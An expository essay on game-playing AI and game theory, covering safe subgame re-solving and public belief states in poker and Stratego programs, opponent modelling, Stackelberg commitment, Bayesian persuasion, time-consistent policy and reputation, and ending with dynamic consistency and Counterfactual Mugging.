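Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, trace the error to the assumption that the opponent's policy stays fixed. In their fix, when the lookahead stops, the program lets the opponent choose among several policies for the rest of the game. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations he can't tell apart. If the choices are Rock, Paper and Scissors, this restores the original game and so gives the right answer. In poker, fewer than ten choices were enough for a program running on a four-core processor to beat two earlier top programs.

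### Re-solving with an opt-out

Burch and colleagues found the first way to improve one part of a policy with a guarantee about the whole policy's exploitability. Exploitability is how much more a policy loses than an equilibrium policy does when each faces an opponent who best-responds to it. In Coin Toss an equilibrium guesser loses nothing on average, so a guesser's exploitability is the most that an owner could average against him.

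The program first calculates what the owner could get from playing each coin against the blueprint, which is $0 with heads and $0.50 with tails. It then sets up an auxiliary game in which heads and tails are equally likely again, whatever the blueprint assumed about the coins she plays. The owner looks at the coin and either opts out, taking the amount just calculated for that side, or enters and faces a new guess. The program solves this game and adopts the guesser's strategy from the solution.

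The guesser can always limit her to the opt-out amounts by repeating the blueprint, so no solution gives her more than that with heads or tails. Her value for each side therefore can't rise, and neither can his exploitability. Always guessing heads now fails, because she would enter with tails and collect $1 instead of $0.50. If he never forfeits, the probability q that he guesses heads must satisfy 1 − 2q ≤ 0 and 2q − 1 ≤ 0.5, so it can be anything from 1/2 to 3/4.

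This is safe but not very good, since the best value of q, 1/4, lies outside the range. The blueprint, including its forfeits, is also a valid solution. A variant called Maxmargin is meant to improve on this by lowering her value below the opt-out amount on both sides, making the smaller of the two reductions as large as possible. It gives q = 5/8 and an exploitability of $0.375.

Brown and Sandholm's own improvement, reach subgame solving, takes into account what the owner gave up in order to get there. Against the blueprint, playing heads was worth 0 to her and selling it was worth $0.50, so playing it was a mistake. They call the difference a gift. The guesser can let playing heads become worth up to $0.50 before she has any reason to do it, so the program raises the opt-out amount for heads from 0 to $0.50. He may now choose any q from 1/4 to 3/4, which includes the best one. The Maxmargin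 rule picks 1/2 from this range, with an exploitability of $0.25. (At this point the paper prints the best policy as heads 3/4 of the time, but by the formula above that would cost him $0.50.)

The program must not use the same gift twice. Suppose that after she plays, a public coin toss sends both players to one of two identical rooms, where he guesses. When she has heads, he could let her win $1 in one room if she gets $0 in the other, because she then averages $0.50 and still has no reason to play rather than sell. But if the program reasons this way in whichever room it reaches, she wins $1 in both, and playing heads beats selling. The program therefore has to divide the gift between the rooms, even though it will only ever act in one.

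The opt-out amounts can also come from an estimate of what the owner would get against the best possible guesser. In Coin Toss those values are $0.50 and −$0.50, which make q = 1/4 the only solution. A program has only estimates of such values, but a crude solution of a game can give good estimates even when its policies are poor. For one cut-down poker game, Brown and Sandholm solved an abstraction 0.02% of that game's size. An opponent could beat its first-player policy by 112 thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet) per hand, yet its estimate of the second player's equilibrium winnings was 35 thousandths, close to the true figure of about 37. Using estimates weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on the size of the errors.

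The table shows exploitability in dollars for Coin Toss and in thousandths of a big blind per hand for two cut-down versions of Texas hold'em.

| Method | Coin Toss | Small game, coarse blueprint | Large game, fine blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 0.50 | 88.69 | 41.41 |
| Unsafe solving | 0.75 | 14.68 | 396.8 |
| Re-solving with an opt-out | 0.25 to 0.50 | 60.16 | 23.11 |
| Maxmargin | 0.375 | 30.05 | 19.50 |
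| Reach solving with Maxmargin | 0.25 | 29.88 | 18.80 |
| Re-solving with estimated values | 0 if exact | 11.66 | 30.09 |

Unsafe solving did surprisingly well in most of Brown and Sandholm's poker experiments, and in the small game it beat every method that has a safety guarantee. In the large game, however, it made a fairly good blueprint almost ten times as exploitable. A player cannot tell from the method which of these will happen. Combining gifts, estimates and an allowance for errors in the estimates gave an exploitability of 10.21 in the small game and 9.84 in the large one, so most of the benefit is available without the risk of a much more exploitable strategy.

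All of this applies to two-player games, where the guarantee relies on one player's gain being the other's loss. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, show how it fails with three players. In one of their examples, the players start in equilibrium, so nobody can gain by deviating alone. The first player then changes her action, which leaves her own payoff the same but moves a point from the second player to the third. The second player could now win his point back by changing his action, so the players are no longer in equilibrium. The opt-out test does not detect this, because he can't end up with more than he had before her change.

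Li and Huang tested re-solving with the standard opt-out in three-player versions of two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. In 29% of updates in Kuhn and 2% in Leduc, it raised the most that any player could gain by deviating, not counting very small rises. They propose calculating an upper limit on the possible harm after each update and keeping the blueprint if that limit is too high. This check blocked every harmful update and still accepted 41% of the standard updates in Kuhn and 86% in Leduc. Pluribus, which beat elite professionals at six-player poker, had no such check.

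### Making beliefs part of the position

ReBeL, the program that Brown and colleagues built, instead changes what counts as a position. They describe a game in which two players each get one of 52 cards and choose between folding, calling and raising. In a second version, the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with every card she might hold. The referee looks at her actual card, draws an action from the probabilities she announced for that card, and plays that action for her.

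Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so everyone can use Bayes' rule to update the probability that she holds each card. The position now consists of the public moves and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Brown and colleagues call this a public belief state. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action. The new game is strategically identical to the old one, but neither player can see anything the other can't, so lookahead makes sense again. In a two-player zero-sum game, each public belief state has a single value, unlike a position defined only by past moves. The player now chooses what to do with every card she might hold, and the program evaluates that choice as a whole.

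Real players don't announce their policies, so the two games are equivalent only under the strong assumption that the policies are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. This is true in training, because the program plays both sides. Brown and colleagues mention the argument that an adversary would eventually work out an agent's policy in repeated play, but the program has no access to a new human opponent's policy.

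If the program chooses its move as if its opponent will follow the policy it has computed for her, it repeats the guesser's mistake. In the modified rock-paper-scissors, it might compute that she plays Rock with probability 0.4001, Paper 0.3999 and Scissors 0.2. Always playing Paper is then a best reply and gains an average of 0.0001 points a game against that policy. But an opponent who knows that the program works this way plays Scissors and wins 2 points every game.

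ReBeL avoids this by randomly choosing which policies to assume the players have been following. It solves each subgame by improving a policy over many rounds, and the average of the policies from all rounds approaches an equilibrium. During play it picks one round at random and acts as if everyone had been following the policies from that round. The belief it uses may be badly wrong on any given occasion, but the opponent can't know which belief it is using. ReBeL can play Rock with certainty on a single occasion, provided that it plays Rock on 40% of occasions overall. Brown and colleagues prove that this method approximates an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if the program's estimates of position values are accurate.

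### From poker to Stratego

Libratus, which used Brown and Sandholm's techniques, was the first program to beat top professionals at heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. In 2017 it beat four of them by a combined 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard deviation of 39. In 2020 ReBeL beat Dong Kim, who had done best of the four against Libratus, by 165 thousandths over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. ReBeL played only one person and the margins of error overlap, so the figures don't show which program was stronger, but ReBeL needed much less expert knowledge of poker. According to Brown and colleagues, every earlier program that searched while playing games of hidden information used unsafe search for at least part of its play, because safe methods' extra constraints hurt performance.

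Public belief states suit poker because two players' hole cards can be dealt in only about 1.6 million ways. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) calculate in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that in this game, the number of positions consistent with the players' common knowledge can reach 10¹⁸. They show two positions that look unrelated but are linked by nine levels of "I think that you think".

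Their program, Obscuro, doesn't list them all. It tracks every position consistent with what it has seen, usually under a million, and samples a few hundred. It builds a game tree from these and from its earlier calculations, dropping any position that Obscuro knows its opponent knows Obscuro has ruled out. It then computes an approximate equilibrium of what remains, expands the tree and repeats until its time runs out. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that dropping positions isn't always sound in theory, since a dropped position could matter to the decision.

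Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the previous best program, and won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength. It then won 16 of 20 against the top-ranked player on chess.com, who had a night to study the first ten games. It randomises less than theory suggests. It chooses among at most three moves, and randomises among them only when it rates its computed policy as safe. With these limits, it scored 70.2% against a version that randomised freely.

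Zhang and Sandholm describe Fog of War chess as the turn-based zero-sum game with the most hidden information for which a superhuman program exists. Stratego, with more than 10³³ ways to arrange the hidden pieces, now fits that description better. Sokota and colleagues' program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss, after training that cost a few thousand dollars. It uses no public belief states. It learns a policy by playing against itself, and learns to guess hidden pieces from those games. During play, it tests moves against sampled guesses, then adjusts its policy for that decision by one more training step rather than playing a full best reply to the guesses, which would risk the mistake from Coin Toss. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, used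 self-play alone to train a program that beat the two strongest human players of that strategy game 189–67 and 32–18.

A policy can win matches and still be easy to exploit, because a match tests it only against the opponents it faces. The Stratego result is better evidence than most that a policy is hard to exploit, because Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

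### Modelling one particular opponent

These programs mostly aim for an equilibrium. This makes sense in two-player zero-sum games because, as Schmid (2021) explains in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, a player who follows an equilibrium policy in both seats can't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. But the policy may win very little. In Coin Toss, guessing heads 25% of the time makes selling and playing equally good for the owner whichever way the coin landed, so the guesser averages 0 however badly the owner plays.

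A Bayesian player instead starts with a prior over the opponent's possible policies, updates it after each hand, and plays a best response to the result. Ganzfried measured what this can gain in Kuhn poker, first against 100 randomly generated opponents with fixed policies. The equilibrium policy that did best against each opponent won an average of $0.173 a hand, compared with $0.576 for a perfect best response.

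The usual way to approximate the Bayesian calculation is to draw a few policies from the prior in advance and update only their probabilities. Ganzfried shows that this may never find the opponent's true policy, even with unlimited data. Suppose an opponent plays Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often, and the modeller's three samples are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A modeller who weights them equally starts with the correct average. But three throws, one of each kind, have a likelihood of 0.032 under the first sample, 0.018 under the second and 0.030 under the third. After 300 throws in equal proportions, he is more than 99% sure of the first sample, so he believes that the opponent plays Rock 20% of the time. More data in the same proportions makes him more certain of this.

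Ganzfried's own algorithm searches the whole space of policies for the one with the highest posterior probability. He proves that it is consistent, meaning that its model approaches the opponent's true policy as the number of games grows. After 3,000 hands it won $0.573 a hand, almost the maximum. The best of the sampling methods won only slightly less, $0.557, even though its model does not converge to the true policy.

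The result covers opponents who never change, and it requires data that can distinguish one policy from another. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, explains why poker data may not do so. A player who folds doesn't show his cards, so two opponents who bet, call and fold equally often overall can look the same in the data, even if they do so with different hands and the best replies to them differ. Playing more hands in the same way may not tell them apart. Guo proposes deliberately taking some hands to a showdown, using only policies whose worst-case loss stays within a fixed limit.

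Even if a player models an opponent's policy perfectly, the best response to it can do badly against other policies. In Coin Toss, if the owner follows the blueprint, a guesser who says heads with probability q gains (q − ¼)/4 a game for any q above 1/4. If she instead knows his policy, he loses q − ¼, which is four times as much. A restricted Nash response is one way to weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. As *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it, the player assumes that the opponent follows the modelled policy with probability x, and otherwise plays rationally in full knowledge of this assumption. The guesser should then say heads 25% of the time if x is below 0.8 and always say heads if it is above. He therefore needs to be 80% sure that the owner won't react, although a 60% belief about the coin was enough to make him always guess heads.

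Larger games can offer a much better trade-off between gain and exploitability. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), Li and Huang report that against one opponent in Leduc poker, a restricted response with x = 0.5 captured 46% of the gain from a full best response with 6% of its exploitability. The figures were quite different for other opponents, so their program adjusts x as evidence comes in. Before it uses a new policy, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against that policy, and rejects the policy if this exceeds a set limit. An error in its model of the opponent can then reduce its winnings, but can't push its expected loss above the limit. Alternating at random between an equilibrium policy and the full best response, using the same model, overshot the limit about 14 times. The check requires computing an exact best response over the whole game, so it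 works only in games small enough to search completely.

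## When does committing to a policy pay?

A poker program that plays an equilibrium could publish its policy and lose nothing, as long as its cards and random numbers stayed secret. When the players' interests aren't directly opposed, publishing can help, because a player who fixes her policy first can influence what the others do. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed this in 1934 for two firms that choose how much to produce. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total quantity and production costs nothing. If the firms choose simultaneously, each produces 4 in equilibrium and earns 16. If one firm can commit to producing 6 before the other decides, the other's best response is to produce 3. The leader then earns 18 and the follower 9.

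The leader's policy isn't ratifiable, because once the follower has settled on 3, the leader could earn 20.25 by cutting her own production to 4.5. But a follower who expected this would produce more than 3, so the leader gains from being unable to change her mind. Thomas Schelling built much of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) around this idea. A negotiator who signs a contract that makes any concession ruinous has fewer options, and may get a better deal because of it.

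### A worse action in the best policy

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a game with two actions for each player. Here it is with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs, which come first in each pair:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The leader gets 1 less from Down than from Up whatever the follower does, so Up dominates Down. If the players move simultaneously, she plays Up, so he plays Left and she gets 2. If she can commit to Down, he plays Right and she gets 3.

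She can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Let d be the probability of Down. Left pays the follower 1 − d and Right pays him d, so he switches from Left to Right as d passes 1/2. The leader's payoff is

V = 2 − d if d is below 1/2, and V = 4 − d if d is above 1/2.

Playing Down more often lowers her payoff, except at d = 1/2, where the follower's switch raises it by 2. She therefore wants to play Down just often enough to make him switch. Her payoff is 3.49 at d = 0.51, and 3.5 at exactly d = 1/2 if he breaks the tie in her favour.

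Dominance compares two actions against the same reply, which is right when the reply is already fixed. But here the follower chooses his reply after learning d. The driverless car has the same problem, except that here the whole reaction is concentrated at one point.

The follower does worse under the mixed commitment. He gets 0.5 if the leader commits to half and half, compared with 1 in the simultaneous game or if she commits to Down.

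Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixed strategy isn't the same as picking a commitment at random. If the leader tosses a coin to choose between Up and Down, and the follower sees the result before he moves, he plays Left after Up and Right after Down. She then averages 2.5, less than she would get from always playing Down.

### What a leader can count on

Committing to a single action can be a mistake. In matching pennies, a player who commits to heads loses every time. But von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that a leader who can commit to any mixed strategy does at least as well as in the simultaneous game. She can commit to her part of her favourite Nash equilibrium. The follower's part is still a best response, so if he breaks ties in her favour, she gets at least her payoff from that equilibrium. If he might break ties against her,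 her possible payoffs form a range, which is still no worse than the range of her Nash equilibrium payoffs.

Their result also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice. A leader with a binding policy therefore does not need a mediator. Conitzer adds that this depends on having only two players. With three or more, the leader may want to coordinate the followers through private signals.

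The best commitment is fairly easy to compute. A method that Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006 considers each of the follower's actions in turn and finds the policy that gives the leader the highest payoff among those to which that action is a best response. Each search is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even when it is large. The method then keeps the best result. In the example, it maximises 2 − d subject to d ≤ 1/2, which gives 2, and then 4 − d subject to d ≥ 1/2, which gives 3.5.

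Trying out a grid of policies would be impractical by comparison, because a leader with ten actions has over 4 trillion policies even if every probability must be a whole percentage. And when Conitzer wrote, nobody knew a fast general method for finding a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game.

The method also explains why ties matter so much. As long as the follower's reply stays the same, the leader's payoff is linear in her probabilities, so she gains by moving them as far as possible in one direction. She stops either at a pure strategy or at a point where he is indifferent between that reply and another. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that if both players' payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability one there is a single best commitment. It is either a pure strategy to which the follower has only one best response, or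 a mixed strategy at which he has another best response that would leave her worse off. In the example, the other response is Left, which would give her 1.5 instead of 3.5.

This fits von Stengel and Zamir's finding that, in almost all games, ties make no difference to the payoff a leader can approach. She can move slightly away from the tie and lose almost nothing. How far she should move depends on how careful the follower is. If he might overlook a difference of up to 0.1 in his own payoff, she should play Down with probability 0.55, which gives her 3.45. This small sacrifice protects her against a loss of 2.

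In a two-player zero-sum game, a player gains nothing by committing to a policy. The follower's best reply is the worst one for the leader, so her best commitment is the policy with the highest worst-case payoff. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, that payoff equals what she gets in equilibrium. In Coin Toss, for example, the guesser can announce that he will say heads 25% of the time and still hold the coin's owner to an average of 0, but no announcement would do better. It also doesn't matter how the follower breaks ties, because replies that are equally good for him are equally bad for the leader.

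### Committing to a way of informing others

An agent can also commit to a policy for passing on information. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and the law requires him to report the full result. He can choose a misleading test, but his policy is a commitment because he can't alter or hide what the test finds.

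Suppose the investigation accuses every guilty defendant, and accuses an innocent one with probability x. By Bayes' rule,

P(guilty | accused) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x),

which is at least 1/2 if x is at most 3/7. The prosecutor wants as many accusations as the judge will believe, so he chooses x = 3/7. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that he designed the investigation to get convictions. Her decision is correct in 70% of cases, no more often than if she had ignored him and acquitted everyone.

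An accusation proves guilt if x = 0 but leaves the probability of guilt at 30% if x = 1. Its meaning depends on what the investigation would have reported about other defendants, just as the meaning of a bet in poker depends on how often the player bluffs. If the prosecutor raises x even slightly above 3/7, the judge stops believing any accusation, and the prosecutor loses the convictions of guilty defendants as well.

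A more elaborate investigation wouldn't help him. The judge's probability of guilt, averaged over all possible reports, must equal the 30% she started with. She convicts only when she is at least 50% sure, so if she convicts in a fraction c of cases, c/2 can't exceed 0.3 and c can't exceed 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this averaging condition is the only limit on what a sender can make a Bayesian receiver believe. To find the sender's best payoff in general, they plot his payoff against the receiver's belief and draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below it. In the example, his payoff is 0 for beliefs below 1/2 and 1 from there on. The curve therefore rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 1/2, and its height at the judge's starting belief of 0.3 is his best payoff, 0.6.

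If the prosecutor could report whatever he liked, he would accuse everyone, and the judge would ignore him and acquit. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, compare this with a prosecutor who can commit to an investigation, but not to one with random results. He does best by revealing the truth, and gets convictions in 30% of cases. Allowing random results raises this to 60%, so half of the total gain depends on randomising.

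They prove that with finitely many states and actions, and for almost all payoffs, a sender gains from commitment exactly when his best committed policy randomises. Suppose the best policy doesn't randomise. The receiver then almost always has a strict preference after each message, so the sender could occasionally swap one message for another without changing how she responds. If he wanted to swap in any state, he could improve the policy by doing so occasionally, which is impossible because the policy is already the best. He therefore already sends the message he would choose without commitment, so commitment adds nothing.

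One consequence is that if a school gains by committing to a grading policy, its best policy sometimes gives different grades to students who are identical in every respect that matters to the school or to employers. Kamenica and Lin also calculate how often commitment does not help. With many states, it does not help for about a quarter of all possible payoffs when there are two actions, and for about one in 27 when there are three.

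Real institutions often have only partial credibility. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* points out that a weaker central bank persuades less because firms no longer take its messages at face value. In the prosecutor's case, the loss of persuasive power can be sudden. Suppose he sometimes gets the chance to rewrite the report, and the judge can't tell when. He will always use it to accuse. If this happens in up to 3/7 of cases, he can compensate by choosing a more accurate investigation, and he still gets convictions in 60% of cases. If it happens more often, too many innocent defendants are accused for the judge to convict on an accusation, however accurate the investigation is, so he gets no convictions.

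### Promises and threats without a binding device

In Conitzer's game, the leader can't get 3 just by saying she will play Down. The follower knows that she would gain 1 by playing Up instead, so he plays Left.

Threats can fail for the same reason. Suppose an established firm earns 4 if a rival stays out of its market. If the rival enters, the firm can share the market, which pays it 2 and the rival 1, or start a price war, which pays it 0 and the rival −1. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm's policy is to fight any entrant and the rival stays out. The threat costs the firm nothing because it never has to fight. But if the rival did enter, the firm would prefer to share.

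Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfection (1965) excludes equilibria like this. It requires the players' policies to form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the policies prevent from happening. The policies meet this requirement only if the rival enters and the firm shares, so the firm gets 2.

Subgame perfection doesn't rule out commitment itself. If the firm can sign a contract that forces it to fight, signing is the first move of a larger game, and a good one unless the rival can first commit to entering. Conitzer accepts this way of describing commitment but finds it awkward for mixed strategies, because the first move then has infinitely many options. He also mentions Schelling's complaint that a theorist who writes commitment into the game as an extra move has left out much of what needs explaining.

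*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that the same problem affects governments. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but if people do build there, it will be worth protecting them with dams and levees. People foresee this and build. Similarly, once someone has invented a product, society gains by letting everyone copy it, but a government that always cancelled patents at that point would discourage inventors.

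Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment is 5 + (e − x)/2 per cent, where x is inflation and e is expected inflation, and that the government wants to minimise a loss of x² + 8 × unemployment. Whatever people expect, its best choice is x = 2. If they expect 0, choosing 2 instead of 0 reduces the loss from 40 to 36. But people who understand the government expect 2, so unemployment stays at 5% and the loss is 44. A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have the same unemployment and a loss of 40.

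The general argument takes two periods. Let π₂ be the government's later policy and x₁ what people do beforehand, which depends on the π₂ they expect. When the time comes to choose π₂, x₁ is in the past, so a government that re-optimises counts only the effects of π₂ from then on. The best plan made at the start would also count

(effect of expected π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on welfare).

Re-optimising leaves this term out, just as the driverless car company's experiment left out the other drivers' reaction. Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is always the best choice given the current situation, so a consistent policy is much like a ratifiable one. In most of the cases they tried, a government that kept re-estimating its model of the economy and re-optimising ended up at a consistent policy that was worse than the best one. In some cases, the process didn't settle down and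 made the economy less stable.

In Kydland and Prescott's argument, the problem arises even though the government takes the entire future into account. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, emphasises that it arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't depend on a conflict of interest. Milton Friedman had earlier argued for fixed rules on the grounds that governments don't know enough about the timing and size of their policies' effects. Kydland and Prescott's argument applies even to a government that knows all this.

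The case for committing to a policy depends on how people form expectations. If they only extrapolated from past inflation, the government could treat their expectations as part of the current state, and ordinary planning would work. Kydland and Prescott acknowledge that economists still disagreed about whether forecasts are rational, but their argument requires only the weaker assumption that people can partly predict how policy will respond to circumstances. This seems hard to deny, since a change of government can alter expectations before any policy has changed.

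Their argument doesn't show that a rule should be rigid. A rule can specify in advance how policy will respond to a recession. But a binding rule may do real damage when something happens that nobody thought to include, and a government has to weigh that risk against the benefit of being believed.

### Reputation

A leader who cannot bind herself to a policy may still get most of the benefit of commitment if she plays many times. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved the standard result in 1989 for one long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once after seeing what happened before.

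Suppose the leader plays Conitzer's game against such a series, and each follower starts out believing there is a 1% chance that the leader is a type who always plays Down. An ordinary leader can imitate this type. A follower who plays Left must think the probability of Down is at most 1/2, so if the leader then plays Down, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that later followers give to this type. After six such rounds that probability is at least 64%, and every follower from then on plays Right.

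If she imitates, she therefore gets 1 in at most six rounds and 3 in every other round. If each round counts for 0.99 times as much as the one before, her average is at least 2.88. She must get at least this much in any equilibrium, since she could always choose to imitate. The followers only need to give even a small positive probability, from the start, to her being committed, though a smaller probability allows a few more bad rounds.

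A reputation for a mixed strategy takes longer to build, because it takes thousands of rounds to distinguish reliably between a leader who plays Down 51% of the time and one who plays it 49% of the time. Fudenberg and Levine extended their result to mixed strategies in 1992, but the leader has to be patient. Security services face the same issue when they randomise patrols. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) writes that the usual reason for treating such a service as a leader is that attackers can watch repeatedly and learn its probabilities. Opponents who learn by trial and error can have a similar effect. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show that a player can secure almost her full commitment value against them.

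Doubt about how committed a leader is can also hurt her. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, studies a borrower who offers an investor an interest rate and can later repay or default. If she defaults, a court takes her assets, whose value only she knows. If the investor knew her assets were worth at least 0.75, she would offer 50% interest, receive 0.5 and gain 0.25. If the investor knew they were worth only 0.24, she couldn't credibly promise more than 20%, because she would default on a larger debt. She would then receive 0.2 and gain 0.16.

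If assets are private, the poorer borrower would gain by copying the richer one's offer and then defaulting. Li proves that every borrower gains only 0.16 when assets are private, even if poor borrowers are very rare. The proof assumes that an investor who sees an unexpected offer attributes it only to borrowers who could gain from making it. Suppose all borrowers offered the same high rate and only the richer ones repaid. A richer borrower could then offer slightly less interest. Defaulters wouldn't benefit from the lower rate, because they don't pay interest, and they would lose from even a slightly smaller loan. The investor should conclude that the offer comes from someone who will repay, and lend almost as much as before. Richer borrowers would therefore abandon the shared offer.

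So a small chance that the leader is unusually committed helps her in Fudenberg and Levine's model, while a small chance that she is unusually weak hurts her in Li's. Li's borrower takes only one loan, whereas Fudenberg and Levine's leader has many rounds in which to prove herself. Li notes that earlier models of long-term relationships gave different results, and suggests that the cause is either the repetition or the way those papers chose among equilibria. For a single transaction, the practical advice is to help the weakest borrowers or show that a particular borrower isn't one of them. A credit rating, for example, would improve a borrower's terms only by raising the lowest asset value the investor has to consider.

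### When the follower can't see clearly

Followers may also misread what the leader has done. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in the follower's observation eliminates the leader's advantage. His example is equivalent to Conitzer's game. Suppose the leader chooses her action first and the follower observes it correctly 99% of the time. If he is certain that she plays Down, he will treat any sign of Up as an error and play Right regardless. But then she does better by playing Up, which gives her 4. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is therefore the one from the simultaneous game, which gives her 2.

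Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on ignoring mixed strategies. In Bagwell's game, there is always a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome if the noise is small. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computes the complete set at 99% accuracy. With the payoffs used here, the three equilibria are as follows:

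| Probability of Down | Follower's reply to a sign of Down | Follower's reply to a sign of Up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | Left | 2 |
| 0.01 | Right 51% of the time | Left | 2.01 |
| 0.99 | Right | Left 51% of the time | 2.99 |

In the last of these equilibria, the leader plays Up 1% of the time, so a sign of Up is as likely to be true as false. This gives the follower a reason to respond to the sign, and his response gives her a reason to keep playing Down. The equilibrium exists as long as his observation is at least 75% accurate.

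Noise therefore doesn't have to destroy the value of commitment, but it allows equilibria in which that value is lost. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows in a more general setting that, for almost all payoffs, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise approximately survives a little noise. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a similar game with signals of different quality, in which the behaviour of experienced players didn't support Bagwell's prediction.

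A related difficulty arises if looking has a cost for the follower. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to look, and if he doesn't look, she has no reason to keep her commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including von Stackelberg's, even a small cost of looking reduces the leader's payoff to what it would be if nobody could observe her.

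In Conitzer's game, the leader can still benefit from commitment when looking is costly. Suppose looking costs the follower 0.02. In one equilibrium, the leader plays Down 98% of the time, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise plays Right without looking. Looking saves him from a mistake in 2% of cases, which exactly offsets the cost. Down gives the leader 3, and Up also averages 3, because it gives her 2 when he looks and 4 when he doesn't. In games where no such equilibrium helps, *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that commitment regains its value if players are prone to error and merely choose better actions more often than worse ones. The follower then has a reason to look, because he can't be sure the leader chose her best action.

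## Should an agent keep to its plan after learning more?

A leader who cannot bind herself to a plan can still benefit from it if the other side rightly expects her to carry it out. But when the time comes to act, she usually knows more than when she made the plan, and she may no longer want to follow it. A way of choosing is dynamically consistent if the plan it ranks best beforehand still ranks best at every later step.

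### Why new information usually leaves a plan intact

Suppose an agent will observe something and then act. A plan f names an action f(o) for each possible observation o. Let U(o, a) be the expected utility of action a once she has seen o and updated by Bayes' rule. Beforehand, the plan is worth

V(f) = Σ P(o) U(o, f(o)).

Each observation has its own term, and the action planned for that observation appears in no other term, so the agent can find the best plan by maximising each term separately. After seeing o, a Bayesian picks the action with the highest U(o, a), which maximises the same term. The best plan and the fresh calculation therefore agree at every observation that had a positive probability.

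For example, the best plan with the sensor that is right 85% of the time is to search whichever room it indicates. If it indicates the left room, the agent thinks there is an 85% chance that the object is there, so she still wants to search that room.

The argument extends to several moves. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, explains that a player who forgets nothing can work backwards from the end of a game, updating as usual, if everything outside her control happens by chance. This no longer works if something in the game responds to what she would do in a situation she may never reach. With two possible observations, her plan might then be worth

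V = P(1) U₁(a₁) + P(2) U₂(a₂, a₁),

where a₁ and a₂ are the actions she plans for each. An agent who makes observation 1 knows that observation 2 didn't happen, so she drops the second term. In the ordinary case this is harmless, because the second term doesn't contain a₁. Here it does, so she chooses a₁ without counting part of its effect on V. Her new beliefs are correct, but she can no longer maximise the terms separately.

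### Three problem cases

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, describes the purest case. Omega, an honest being that can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks a woman for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after tails. She first hears of the arrangement when the coin has already landed tails. If she is certain to pay when asked, her policy is worth

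½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = $4,950,

and refusing is worth nothing. But after tails only the −100 is left, and she will never meet Omega again. (The agent who could take 5 in room A, or leave it for the sake of a payoff in room B, had the same problem.) The prediction doesn't have to be perfect. If Omega is right with probability r whatever her policy, paying is the better policy whenever r is above 50.5%.

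According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, causal and evidential theorists would both see the value of agreeing beforehand to pay, but would refuse when asked. In Newcomb's problem, an evidential theorist takes one box because that choice is good evidence that the box is full. Here she already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying can't be evidence of a prize.

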